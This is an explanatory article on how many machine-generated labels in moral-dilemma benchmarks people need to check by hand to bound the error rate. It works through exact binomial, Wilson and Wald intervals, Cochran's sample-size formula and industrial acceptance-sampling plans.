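# Sample sizes needed to bound error rates in machine-labeled moral benchmarks

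## What does a human spot check of machine-made moral labels measure?

Researchers use benchmarks to study how language models handle moral questions. A benchmark is a large set of written situations with a rule for scoring the models' choices. The situations usually carry labels, such as the value an action serves or whether a principle supports or opposes the action. In many recent benchmarks, a language model assigned these labels. In a spot check, people review a random sample of the machine labels to estimate how many in the whole dataset are wrong.

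In an invented item, your sister missed a day of work for a job interview at another company. Her manager, a friend of yours, asks you whether she was ill. Do you cover for her?

| Option | Value the model assigned |
|---|---|
| Say that she was ill | Loyalty |
| Tell the manager the truth | Honesty |

A checker reads the dilemma and decides whether the two values fit. Most people would accept this pair. If the model had written "creativity" beside the lie, most would reject it. "Professionalism" beside the truth would be harder to judge. An item's two values could count as separate labels, but the simplest convention treats them as one label, which is wrong if either value is wrong.

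*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used GPT-4 to write everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each, then to list the people involved and the values behind each action. The published set has 1,360 dilemmas, 80 from each of 17 topics. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built 3,000 dilemmas about risky behavior by AI systems and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the values behind each action into 16 classes. If a tested model chooses to report that data were falsified, the benchmark counts that as preferring truthfulness to the value assigned to the other action, so a wrong label credits the model with a preference it may not have shown.

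People check only a few of the labels because their time is expensive. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, list ten value benchmarks including their own. People and models built nine of the ten together, and those nine range from 709 items to about 98,400. A single research project can also need thousands of labels, and *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used 25,352 annotations by one model. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, extracted the same kinds of information from research papers by hand and by machine. They put the staff time for 41 papers at about €6,300, or roughly €154 a paper. The model run that yielded data on 1,603 papers cost €8,300, or roughly €5 a paper.

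A second model could check the labels for less money than a person, but both models could be wrong even when they agree. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers that high agreement between models does not by itself show that the labels are valid.

### The error rate and the sample

In a dataset of N labeled items, the error rate p is the share of the N labels that fail the chosen human standard. Finding p exactly requires checking every label, but a checker who reviews n items and finds k errors can estimate it as k/n.

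Suppose 240 labels in a set of 3,000 are wrong, so the error rate p is 8%. One reviewer draws 100 items, finds 5 errors and reports 5%. Another draws a different 100, finds 11 and reports 11%. Both may have judged every item correctly and reported different rates only because their samples differed.

The estimate is good only if the sample is random, which in the simplest design means that every item has the same chance of selection. Checkers often have reasons to choose items another way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the tested models gave the same answer, which differed from the official one. An automated verifier then found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. The audit states that this is not the benchmarks' error rate, because it had searched where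 errors were likely. A sample can also be biased without favoring errors. For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum and examined the three most similar dilemmas for each, 90 in all. This was a reasonable way to check whether the dilemmas resemble real ones, but it doesn't estimate how many value labels in the full set are wrong.

Reviewers can look for errors and estimate their rate in the same check if they keep the two samples separate. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) drew 293 machine-labeled records at random and added every record the labeling model had marked as low-confidence. People reviewed both sets, but the study used only the 293 random records to estimate accuracy on the records nobody had checked.

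A random sample can also stop being random during the review if the checker skips items that are hard to judge. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about US regulations, one author checked model labels by hand and upheld 97 of the 102 they could decide. The author marked two others "unsure" because the comments gave no clue about who had written them. Such items are probably not typical of the rest, so a report should state how many there were and how they were treated.

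### How much the count can vary

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible result. If a share p of the labels is wrong and a checker draws n of them at random, the chance of finding exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Take a dataset in which 10% of the labels are wrong and a check of 20 items. The expected number of errors is 2, but the actual count varies a good deal:

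| Errors found in 20 items | Chance if 10% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 27.0% |
| 2 | 28.5% |
| 3 | 19.0% |
| 4 or more | 13.3% |

About one check in eight would find nothing wrong at all.

The formula is for sampling with replacement, where a checker could draw the same item twice, but real checkers review each item only once. Ignoring this difference makes the limits slightly too cautious, though the effect is tiny when the sample is a small part of the dataset. The size of the dataset therefore hardly matters. Twenty random items from a set of 3,000 constrain the error rate about as well as twenty from a set of 200,000.

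### What 95% confidence means

Now turn the problem around. A checker has reviewed 20 random items and found no errors. Which error rates does this rule out?

If the error rate p were 30%, a sample of 20 labels would contain no errors about 0.08% of the time. If p were 5%, this would happen 36% of the time. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate at which the chance of an error-free sample is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 13.9%. The sample rules out higher error rates in the sense that any of them would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. A limit calculated this way, directly from the binomial distribution, is called an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit.

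The 95% describes how often the method gives an upper bound at or above the true error rate. If the true rate is 15%, a checker who finds no errors will report a bound of 13.9%, which is too low. Finding one error gives a bound of 21.6%, which is above the true rate, and finding more raises it further. The method therefore fails only when the checker finds no errors, which happens in 3.9% of samples. This failure rate differs for other true rates but never exceeds 5%.

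The chance that a dataset with a clean sample has an error rate below 13.9% depends on the error rates of the datasets people check, so it need not be 95%. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 datasets have an error rate of 15% and the other 50 have an error rate of 5%. Checks of 20 items would come back clean for about 37 of the datasets with 15% error and 18 of those with 5%. Two thirds of the clean results would then come from datasets above the bound, even though only about 4% of the datasets above the bound passed the check, which is within the 5% the method allows. The bound uses only the sample, so a reader who has good evidence about how accurately a model usually labels should use that evidence as well.

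This bound is one-sided, so the entire 5% risk is that it underestimates the error rate. Many papers instead report two-sided intervals, which have a lower and an upper limit and a 2.5% risk at each end. Someone deciding whether to trust a dataset usually needs to know how high the error rate could be, which the one-sided bound gives directly.

### Wrong by whose standard?

In a spot check, an error is a label that a chosen human standard rejects. The standard includes the instructions, the people who apply them and the rule for combining their verdicts, any of which could be disputed. The sample size calculations don't settle what makes a moral label wrong.

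A label can be wrong even if the dilemma it describes has no right answer. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) holds that moral dilemmas have no ground truth, and Chiu and colleagues describe their everyday dilemmas as having "no definitive right answers". But the label in the invented item records only that lying for your sister would be an act of loyalty, and people who disagree about whether to lie can still agree about that. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, argue that with language data in general, a wrong label for an ambiguous item may be fairly easy to recognize even when it is impossible to name the single true one. For such items they would have the checker judge only whether the label makes sense in its context. This argument is weaker when the label is itself a moral verdict, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", because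 the standard is then somebody's moral view and the error rate measures departure from that view.

The measured error rate also depends on how reviewers' verdicts are combined. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to produce 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations, and they say they do not assume its output is correct or representative. People reviewed 10% of the dataset. All three reviewers approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and 87% of the labels for whether each one supports or opposes the action. If one objection is enough to reject a label, the error shares in the sample are 9% and 13%. If rejection takes a majority, the shares are the same or lower, even though the labels and the reviewers' opinions of them have not changed. Under either rule, reviewers' mistakes can also affect the shares.

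Counting errors requires a yes-or-no verdict on each label, and not every human check provides one. For the AI-risk dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues asked two people to rate how strongly each value supported its action, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 150 of the 3,000 items. The mean rating was 4.25. An error rate can't be calculated from that mean alone, because someone would have to decide which scores count as rejection, such as whether a 3 does, and then count them.

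It also matters whether the checker sees the machine's label. In *DOCKET* the checker did, so the paper calls its check a verification rather than a blind re-annotation. Approving a label is easier than arriving at the same one unprompted, so this kind of check may well give a lower error rate than a blind one would.

### How researchers check labels in practice

The fullest record of how researchers check dataset labels comes from Klie and colleagues, who examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, using a catalog from November 2022. Only 54 papers, or 18% of those with human annotation, gave an error rate. Together they reported 80 error rates, 64 of them from a sample of the data. The median sample was 200 items. No paper justified its sample size statistically. Most picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage of the dataset such as 5%.

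Checking a fixed percentage of items is the worse of the two habits, because precision depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. A 5% check covers 50 items in a dataset of 1,000 but 5,000 in a dataset of 100,000. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people check about 1% of 97,696 machine-labeled election posts, citing labor costs for the limit and simulation evidence that 1% can be enough. That gave them 1,000 posts, a large sample by the standards of the field, but 1% of 3,000 moral dilemmas would be only 30.

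The median error rate in the survey was 6%. In a sample of the median size, 200 items, that would mean 12 errors, with an exact two-sided 95% interval of 3.1% to 10.2%. Klie and colleagues advise checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, because at a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 456 is enough to reduce the margin to about two percentage points. However, a larger sample does not correct a faulty standard for judging the labels. In TACRED, a dataset from the same survey, a check of 300 items had suggested an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later review of every item found 23.9%. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance in a random sample of 300.

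One person coded the papers in the survey, and the catalog favored popular datasets, so the authors consider their picture optimistic. The survey also largely predates labeling by large language models. The closest equivalent it covers is a group of 293 papers whose data came from automatic methods, such as web crawling or matching text against an existing database. Only 16 of them had people validate the result, and ten gave an error rate, with a median of 8.55% and a maximum of 16.6%.

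Newer surveys do cover language models, though they mostly record whether anybody checked the output and not how many items they checked:

- Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on annotation with language models in the social sciences. Of the 85 that recommend the practice, 48 disregard validation.
- Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found 679 papers on text generation, from 2020 to 2025, that used a model to judge the quality of texts. In 254 of them, or 37%, the researchers compared the model's judgments with human ones.
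- *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen had no human expert in the validation, and another 21 had between one and four.
- Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Models generated at least some of the items in 31% of them, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

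These are different fields, and judging a text is not quite the same as labeling a dilemma. Still, the surveys give little reason to think that checking has become routine since 2022. The figures from Klie and colleagues remain the most useful on sample sizes.

Some researchers do calculate their sample size. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* sampled 293 random records, based on Cochran's formula, which gives the sample size needed for a chosen margin of error. The chosen margin was five percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual form of the formula assumes that the share being estimated is one half, where sampling error is greatest. At a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 293 has a margin of about 2.5 points, whereas a five-point margin would be poor for a rate that low.

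## What error rates can a sample of 50, 100 or 200 items rule out?

A checker who finds no errors in 50 random labels can rule out error rates above 5.8%. Finding none in 100 rules out rates above 3.0%, and finding none in 200 rules out rates above 1.5%. Samples with errors rule out less. With 5 errors in 100 labels, the upper bound is 10.2%, about twice the sample's error rate.

These figures assume a random sample, a checker who judges every label correctly, and errors that are independent, so that one wrong label doesn't make another more likely.

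### A sample with no errors

The bound for a clean sample of 20 came from setting (1 − p)²⁰, the chance that all 20 labels are right, to 5%. For n items the equation becomes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 items, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, so the bound is 1 − 0.9705, or 2.95%. The last column of the table shows how many wrong labels each bound would allow in a dataset the size of the 3,000 AI-risk dilemmas.

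| Items checked, no errors | Upper bound | 3/n | Wrong labels still possible among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 174 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 88 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 44 |

The third column uses the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it never overstates what the sample rules out.

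Medicine has used this rule for decades, because a treatment that has harmed nobody so far may still be dangerous. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial has not shown a particular side effect. The medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, but its inventor is unknown.

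The same equation gives the number of error-free items needed to rule out a chosen error rate: 29 for 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. Most checks of a useful size will find at least one error, though. Even if only 2% of the labels are wrong, which would be good for a machine-labeled dataset, the chance of finding no errors is 36% in a sample of 50, 13% in a sample of 100 and 2% in a sample of 200.

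### A sample with some errors

If the checker finds k errors, the upper bound is the error rate p at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors 5% of the time. At that p, the binomial probabilities of 0 through k errors add up to 0.05. When k = 0, the sum has only one term, and the equation is the one above. For other values of k there is no simple formula, but a computer can solve for p immediately.

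| Errors found | Upper bound, 50 items | Upper bound, 100 items | Upper bound, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% |

The first error raises the bound more than any later one. In a sample of 100, it adds 1.7 percentage points, while the fifth adds 1.3. Doubling the sample roughly halves the bound if the number of errors stays the same, but a larger sample usually contains more errors. If a checker finds 5 errors in the first 100 items and 5 more in the next 100, the bound falls only from 10.2% to 8.3%.

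To build the exact two-sided 95% interval for 5 errors in 100, the checker tries different error rates. For each rate, the checker calculates how often a sample of 100 would contain 5 or more errors and how often it would contain 5 or fewer.

| Supposed error rate | Chance of 5 or more errors in 100 | Chance of 5 or fewer errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.64% | 2.5% | 99.4% |
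| 2% | 5.1% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 56.4% | 61.6% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 5.8% |
| 11.28% | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| 12% | 99.5% | 1.5% |

The interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At an error rate of 1.64%, the chance of 5 or more errors is 2.5%. The chance is smaller at lower rates, so the interval excludes a rate of 1%. At 11.28%, the chance of 5 or fewer errors is 2.5%, and it is smaller at higher rates such as 12%.

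Statistical software avoids trial and error by using an equivalent form, given in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013), in which the limits are quantiles of the beta distribution. For k errors in n items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In Excel, this is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k), which returns 0.102 for 5 errors in 100 items.

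### One limit or two

For the same sample, the one-sided upper limit is 10.2% and the two-sided upper limit is 11.3%. The two-sided limit is higher because it allows only a 2.5% chance of falling below the true error rate, compared with 5% for the one-sided limit. For a sample of 100 with no errors found, the one-sided limit is 3.0% and the two-sided limit is 3.6%.

A reader who wants to know whether the error rate is below 10% can use the upper end of a published two-sided 95% interval as a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound. Comparing one paper's one-sided bound with another paper's two-sided interval would mislead the reader unless they first converted one into the other.

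The lower limit can be used to test a reported accuracy, but not to show that the labels are good enough to use. If a paper reports that its labels are at least 99% accurate and a check of 100 finds 5 errors, the lower limit of 1.6% is evidence against the paper's figure, which implies an error rate of at most 1%.

### How many errors are too many?

A sample rules out a particular error rate if at most 5% of samples of the same size, drawn from a dataset with that rate, would contain as few errors or fewer.

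Take 10% and a sample of 100. A dataset with a 10% error rate yields 4 errors or fewer in 2.4% of samples, and 5 or fewer in 5.8%. So 4 errors are few enough and 5 are too many. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| Rate to rule out | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 1 error | at most 4 errors | at most 12 errors |
| 5% | impossible | at most 1 error | at most 4 errors |
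| 2% | impossible | impossible | no errors |

"Impossible" means that even a sample with no errors can't rule out the rate at 95% confidence. When 5% of the labels are wrong, 7.7% of samples of 50 contain no errors, so a sample of 50 can't rule out a 5% error rate. For the same reason, a sample of 100 can't rule out 2%. A sample of 200 with no errors can rule out 2%, but one with a single error can't, because 8.9% of samples of 200 contain at most one error when the error rate is 2%.

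A sample's error rate must be well below the rate it is meant to rule out. To rule out 10%, at most 2% of the items can be errors in a sample of 50, 4% in a sample of 100 and 6% in a sample of 200. This higher allowance is the main practical advantage of a larger sample. If a dataset's true error rate is 5%, a sample of 50 items will usually fail to rule out 10%, but a sample of 200 will usually succeed.

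The table also shows that finding 95 of 100 checked items correct doesn't rule out a 10% error rate, though readers may assume it does. The estimated error rate is 5%, but the upper bound is 10.2%. With one fewer error, the bound would be 8.9%. Because such a small change in the bound can reverse the verdict, a paper should print n, k and the bound as well as any verdict. A researcher who fixes the permitted number of errors in advance has an accept-or-reject rule, which must also limit the chance of rejecting a good dataset.

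### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Introductory statistics courses usually teach a simpler interval, called the Wald interval. It takes the share of errors in the sample, p̂ = k/n, and adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 5 errors in 100, this formula gives 0.7% to 9.3%, and the upper end is two points below the exact limit. For a sample of 100 with no errors, it gives 0% to 0%, which would rule out any errors in the thousands of unchecked labels. The formula uses the sample's own error rate to calculate how much that rate could vary, so when the sample happens to contain few errors, both the estimate and the margin are too small.

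The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this. For each possible error rate p, it asks whether the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of p, and calculates the standard error from p rather than from the sample. The interval contains every p that passes. Solving for the two limits gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The two-sided 95% intervals for a sample of 100 compare as follows:

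| Errors in 100 | Exact | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.1% to 15.9% |

The exact and Wilson intervals have nearly the same upper limits, while the Wald interval is too low throughout. With one error, its lower limit is also below zero, which is impossible for an error rate.

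Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often nominal 95% Wald intervals contain the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, they contain it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591 but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. Adding one item can therefore make the method much less reliable, even when the sample is large. Brown and colleagues also point out that the usual textbook condition for using the interval, that np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, can't be checked without knowing the true rate p and doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, the condition holds, but the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

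Tests of language models have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) ran similar simulations for checks of machine-labeled text. With high accuracy and fewer than 50 items, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. The formula therefore works worst when labels are accurate, which is the result a dataset's makers hope for.

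McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, found that the Wald interval performs about as well as the alternatives once the sample is large enough that the interval's margin of error is at most half the error rate. That requires about 140 items for an error rate of 10%, 292 for 5% and about 1,500 for 1%, so a check of 50, 100 or 200 labels will usually be too small.

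### Exact or Wilson?

The choice between the exact and Wilson intervals is less clear-cut. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but it usually covers more than that, which many statisticians consider wasteful. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two errors and two correct items and then using the Wald formula. For 5 errors in 100, this gives 1.9% to 11.5%. Anglin also prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, for its simplicity, while Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

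In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) instead recommend the exact method for checking dataset labels, because they would rather check slightly too many items than rely on an approximation that can break down. Thulin shows that for large samples the exact interval is longer than Wilson's by only about 1/n on average, which would be one percentage point with 100 items and half a point with 200. In the example with 5 errors, the difference is 0.6 points.

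Most of these recommendations concern two-sided intervals. The case for the exact method is stronger for a one-sided upper bound. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) plots the coverage of one-sided limits for samples of 20. The exact limit's coverage is above the nominal level at almost every error rate. Wilson's coverage is closer to the nominal level but sometimes falls below it.

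The following table gives the chance, for a sample of 100, that each method's one-sided 95% bound is below the true error rate. That chance should be at most 5%.

| True error rate | Exact bound too low | Wilson bound too low | Wald bound too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 11.7% |

The Wilson method's bound falls below the true error rate slightly more often than its stated confidence level allows. This can change which rates a sample appears to rule out. If a sample of 100 has no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.6% and the exact bound is 3.0%. If it has 5 errors, the Wilson bound is 9.9%, so it rules out an error rate of 10%, while the exact bound doesn't. A paper that claims to have ruled out a rate should probably use the exact method, because it maintains its stated confidence level at every true error rate.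 Either method is acceptable for describing a dataset, and both are far better than Wald.

The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its upper bound equals the exact bound for a sample with one more correct item, so the two are almost the same. After a sample of 100 with no errors, the Bayesian bound is 2.9%. Unlike with the exact bound, a reader can say there is a 95% probability that this dataset's error rate is lower, but only if they accept the starting assumption. Few people would think beforehand that a model is as likely to get 90% of its labels wrong as 5%.

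### Small datasets

The binomial formula assumes that the same item can be drawn more than once, but a checker reviews each item only once. This difference starts to matter when the sample is a sizable part of the dataset. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues therefore use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. They cite a rule of thumb that the binomial is an adequate substitute when the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset.

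DailyDilemmas has 1,360 items, so a sample of 100 meets this condition, but a sample of 200, at 15% of the items, does not. Suppose a checker reviews 200 items and finds no errors. If the whole set contains W wrong labels, the first item is right with probability (1,360 − W)/1,360. If it is right, the second is right with probability (1,359 − W)/1,359, and so on. The probability of finding no errors is the product of all 200 factors, which is 5.6% for W = 18 and 4.8% for W = 19. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out 19 or more wrong labels but not 18, an error rate of 1.3%. The binomial bound of 1.5% allows up to 20.

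Even when the sample is 15% of the dataset, the correction removes only two labels from the bound. It helps more with smaller datasets. The D2VBench comparison includes nine benchmarks built jointly by people and models. The smallest has 709 items, and a sample of 200 with no errors would put the upper bound at 8 wrong labels, or 1.1%.

For a sample with errors, multiplying the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)) gives a quick approximation. With 200 items out of 1,360, this factor is 0.92, so the margin shrinks by 8%.

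The correction applies only when the researcher wants the error rate of these 1,360 labels. A researcher who plans to generate another 10,000 dilemmas with the same model and prompt wants to know how often that process makes mistakes. The existing dataset is itself a sample from that process, so the uncorrected bound is the right one. Anglin makes a similar distinction between a classifier that will label only the texts at hand and one that will also label others.

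### Where "385 items" comes from

Papers that justify their sample size at all often arrive at 385. The number comes from Cochran's formula, which turns the Wald formula around. If e is the desired margin of error and p is a guess at the rate, the required sample is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With e = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the result is 384.16, which rounds up to 385. *IncompeBench* (Clavié, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to produce more than 125,000 labels of how well songs matched search queries, then selected 385 for people to review, citing this formula with a five-point margin.

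A margin of five points either way is much less useful for label errors than for an opinion poll in which about half the public supports each side. If the error rate is about 5%, the range is 0% to 10%, which includes both a nearly perfect dataset and one in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. The formula for sample size still works, but the researcher needs to use a smaller margin in it.

The 385 items are nevertheless better than their stated margin suggests, because error rates are usually far from the 50% that the calculation assumed. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 385 has a margin of about 2.2 points. A researcher who really wanted a five-point margin at that rate would need only 73 items by the same formula:

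| Desired margin | Items if p = 50% | Items if p = 10% | Items if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 139 | 73 |
| 2.5 points | 1,537 | 554 | 292 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 | 1,825 |

The usual calculation therefore combines a pessimistic guess of 50% for the error rate with a very loose margin. Their effects on the sample size partly cancel out, so 385 happens to be a fairly good number. Thulin calls the 50% guess needlessly conservative in most cases, but warns that a guess closer to zero than the true rate makes the sample too small. A researcher who expects an error rate of 5% could plan for 10% to be safe.

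McGrath and Burke suggest setting the margin at between a tenth and a half of the expected rate. For an expected error rate of 5%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points requires about 7,300 items, and a margin of 2.5 points requires 292. Only samples near the smaller size are realistic for human checks of moral labels. A fixed margin can work badly for rare errors. In one of their examples, planning for a four-point margin with p = 0.5 gives a sample of about 600 items, but if the true rate is 0.1%, the resulting Wald interval contains that rate only 45% of the time.

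The figure of 292 is also slightly too low because it relies on the Wald interval. For the same precision at a 5% error rate, Anglin gives 314 items with the Agresti–Coull interval. Thulin gives 329 for an exact interval with an average total width of five points, but advises against describing such an interval as "plus or minus" a margin, since most of it lies above the estimate when the estimate is near zero.

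The margin applies only to a rate estimated from the whole sample. Clavié and colleagues reported accuracy separately for each of four relevance labels, and the lowest was 83%. If they had divided their 385 items equally among the labels, each would have had about 96 items, and the margin around the 83% would be about 7.5 points.

The required sample is smaller when the dataset is small. The usual adjustment divides the initial sample size, n₀, by 1 + (n₀ − 1)/N, where N is the number of items in the dataset. For the 1,360 items of DailyDilemmas, this reduces the sample from 385 to 300.

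Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, used the same formula with better inputs. GPT-5 had sorted 99,406 sentences containing "consider" by the verb's meaning. Earlier tests suggested high accuracy, so they assumed 96% accuracy instead of 50%, and they chose a margin of error of one percentage point. After adjusting for the size of the dataset, they needed to check 1,454 sentences. They found 14 errors, a rate of just under 1%. If the sentences are treated as a simple random sample, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. Their sample was nearly four times as large as the standard 385, and the meaning of a verb is probably quicker to judge than a moral dilemma.

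A researcher who can't check that many items can still put an upper bound on the error rate, which is more useful than a margin of error. A sample of 385 items is enough to show that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, as long as it contains no more than 11 errors. If it contains 19, which is about 5% of the sample, the upper bound is about 7%.

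## How large a sample does an accept-or-reject decision need?

If an error rate of 5% is unacceptable and 1% is fine, a researcher deciding whether to use a dataset can check 181 random labels and accept the dataset if at most 4 are wrong. This is the smallest sample that keeps the chance of a wrong decision below 5% at either error rate. If the acceptable rate is 2% instead of 1%, the sample has to grow to 386.

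Such a rule is called an acceptance plan and is written (n, c), where n is the number of items checked and c is the most wrong labels it allows. Accepting at most 4 errors in 181 items is the same as requiring an exact upper bound below 5%, because the bound is just under 5% with 4 errors and above 5% with 5. An acceptance plan also limits how often a good dataset is rejected.

### A method from telephone factories

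Acceptance sampling began in the 1920s in the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose inspectors had to judge large lots of parts without examining every piece. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes a procedure in which the inspector examines a random sample and accepts the lot if the number of defects doesn't exceed a fixed limit. Otherwise the inspector examines every remaining piece.

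In their worked example, lots of 1,000 pieces normally have 1% defects, and a lot with 5% is unsatisfactory. They set the chance of accepting such a lot at 10%. Their charts gave a sample of 130 pieces, with the lot accepted if the sample had at most 3 defects. The inspector would examine an average of 164 pieces per lot, including the full inspection of lots that fail.

A smaller sample could have given the same protection, but it would have rejected more good lots. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares several plans for lots of 1,000 pieces with a normal defect rate of 0.45%. Each plan gives a lot with 3% defects a 10% chance of passing.

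| Sample | Defects allowed | Normal lots that fail | Average pieces examined per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The smallest sample leads to the most work, because more than a quarter of the normal lots go on to full inspection. Similarly, if a good machine-labeled dataset fails, somebody has to relabel it, review it by hand or abandon it, and any of these can waste more work than checking another hundred items would have taken.

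The method spread from telephones to military procurement. According to *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024), the US Army and Navy used separate sampling schemes in the Second World War and merged them into one standard in 1950. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its version in 1974 and now has one standard for a continuing series of lots and another for isolated lots. A published benchmark is usually closer to an isolated lot.

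### The two risks

A plan needs two error rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a dataset with the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts one with the unacceptable rate. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the acceptable rate the "acceptable quality level".

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of acceptance is the binomial probability of finding c errors or fewer:

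P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c

Calculating this for every p gives the plan's acceptance curve, which engineers call the operating characteristic curve. The table gives five points on the curves of three plans.

| True error rate | Check 59, allow 0 | Check 181, allow 4 | Check 386, allow 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.3% | 96.4% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 30.4% | 70.3% | 95.1% |
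| 3% | 16.6% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| 4% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

All three plans reject a dataset with a 5% error rate about 95% of the time, so a researcher who cared only about the consumer's risk would choose the one with the smallest sample, which is to check 59 items and allow no errors. But that plan also rejects a dataset with a 1% error rate 45% of the time. Checking 181 items and allowing 4 errors cuts the producer's risk to 3.6% with almost no change in the consumer's risk.

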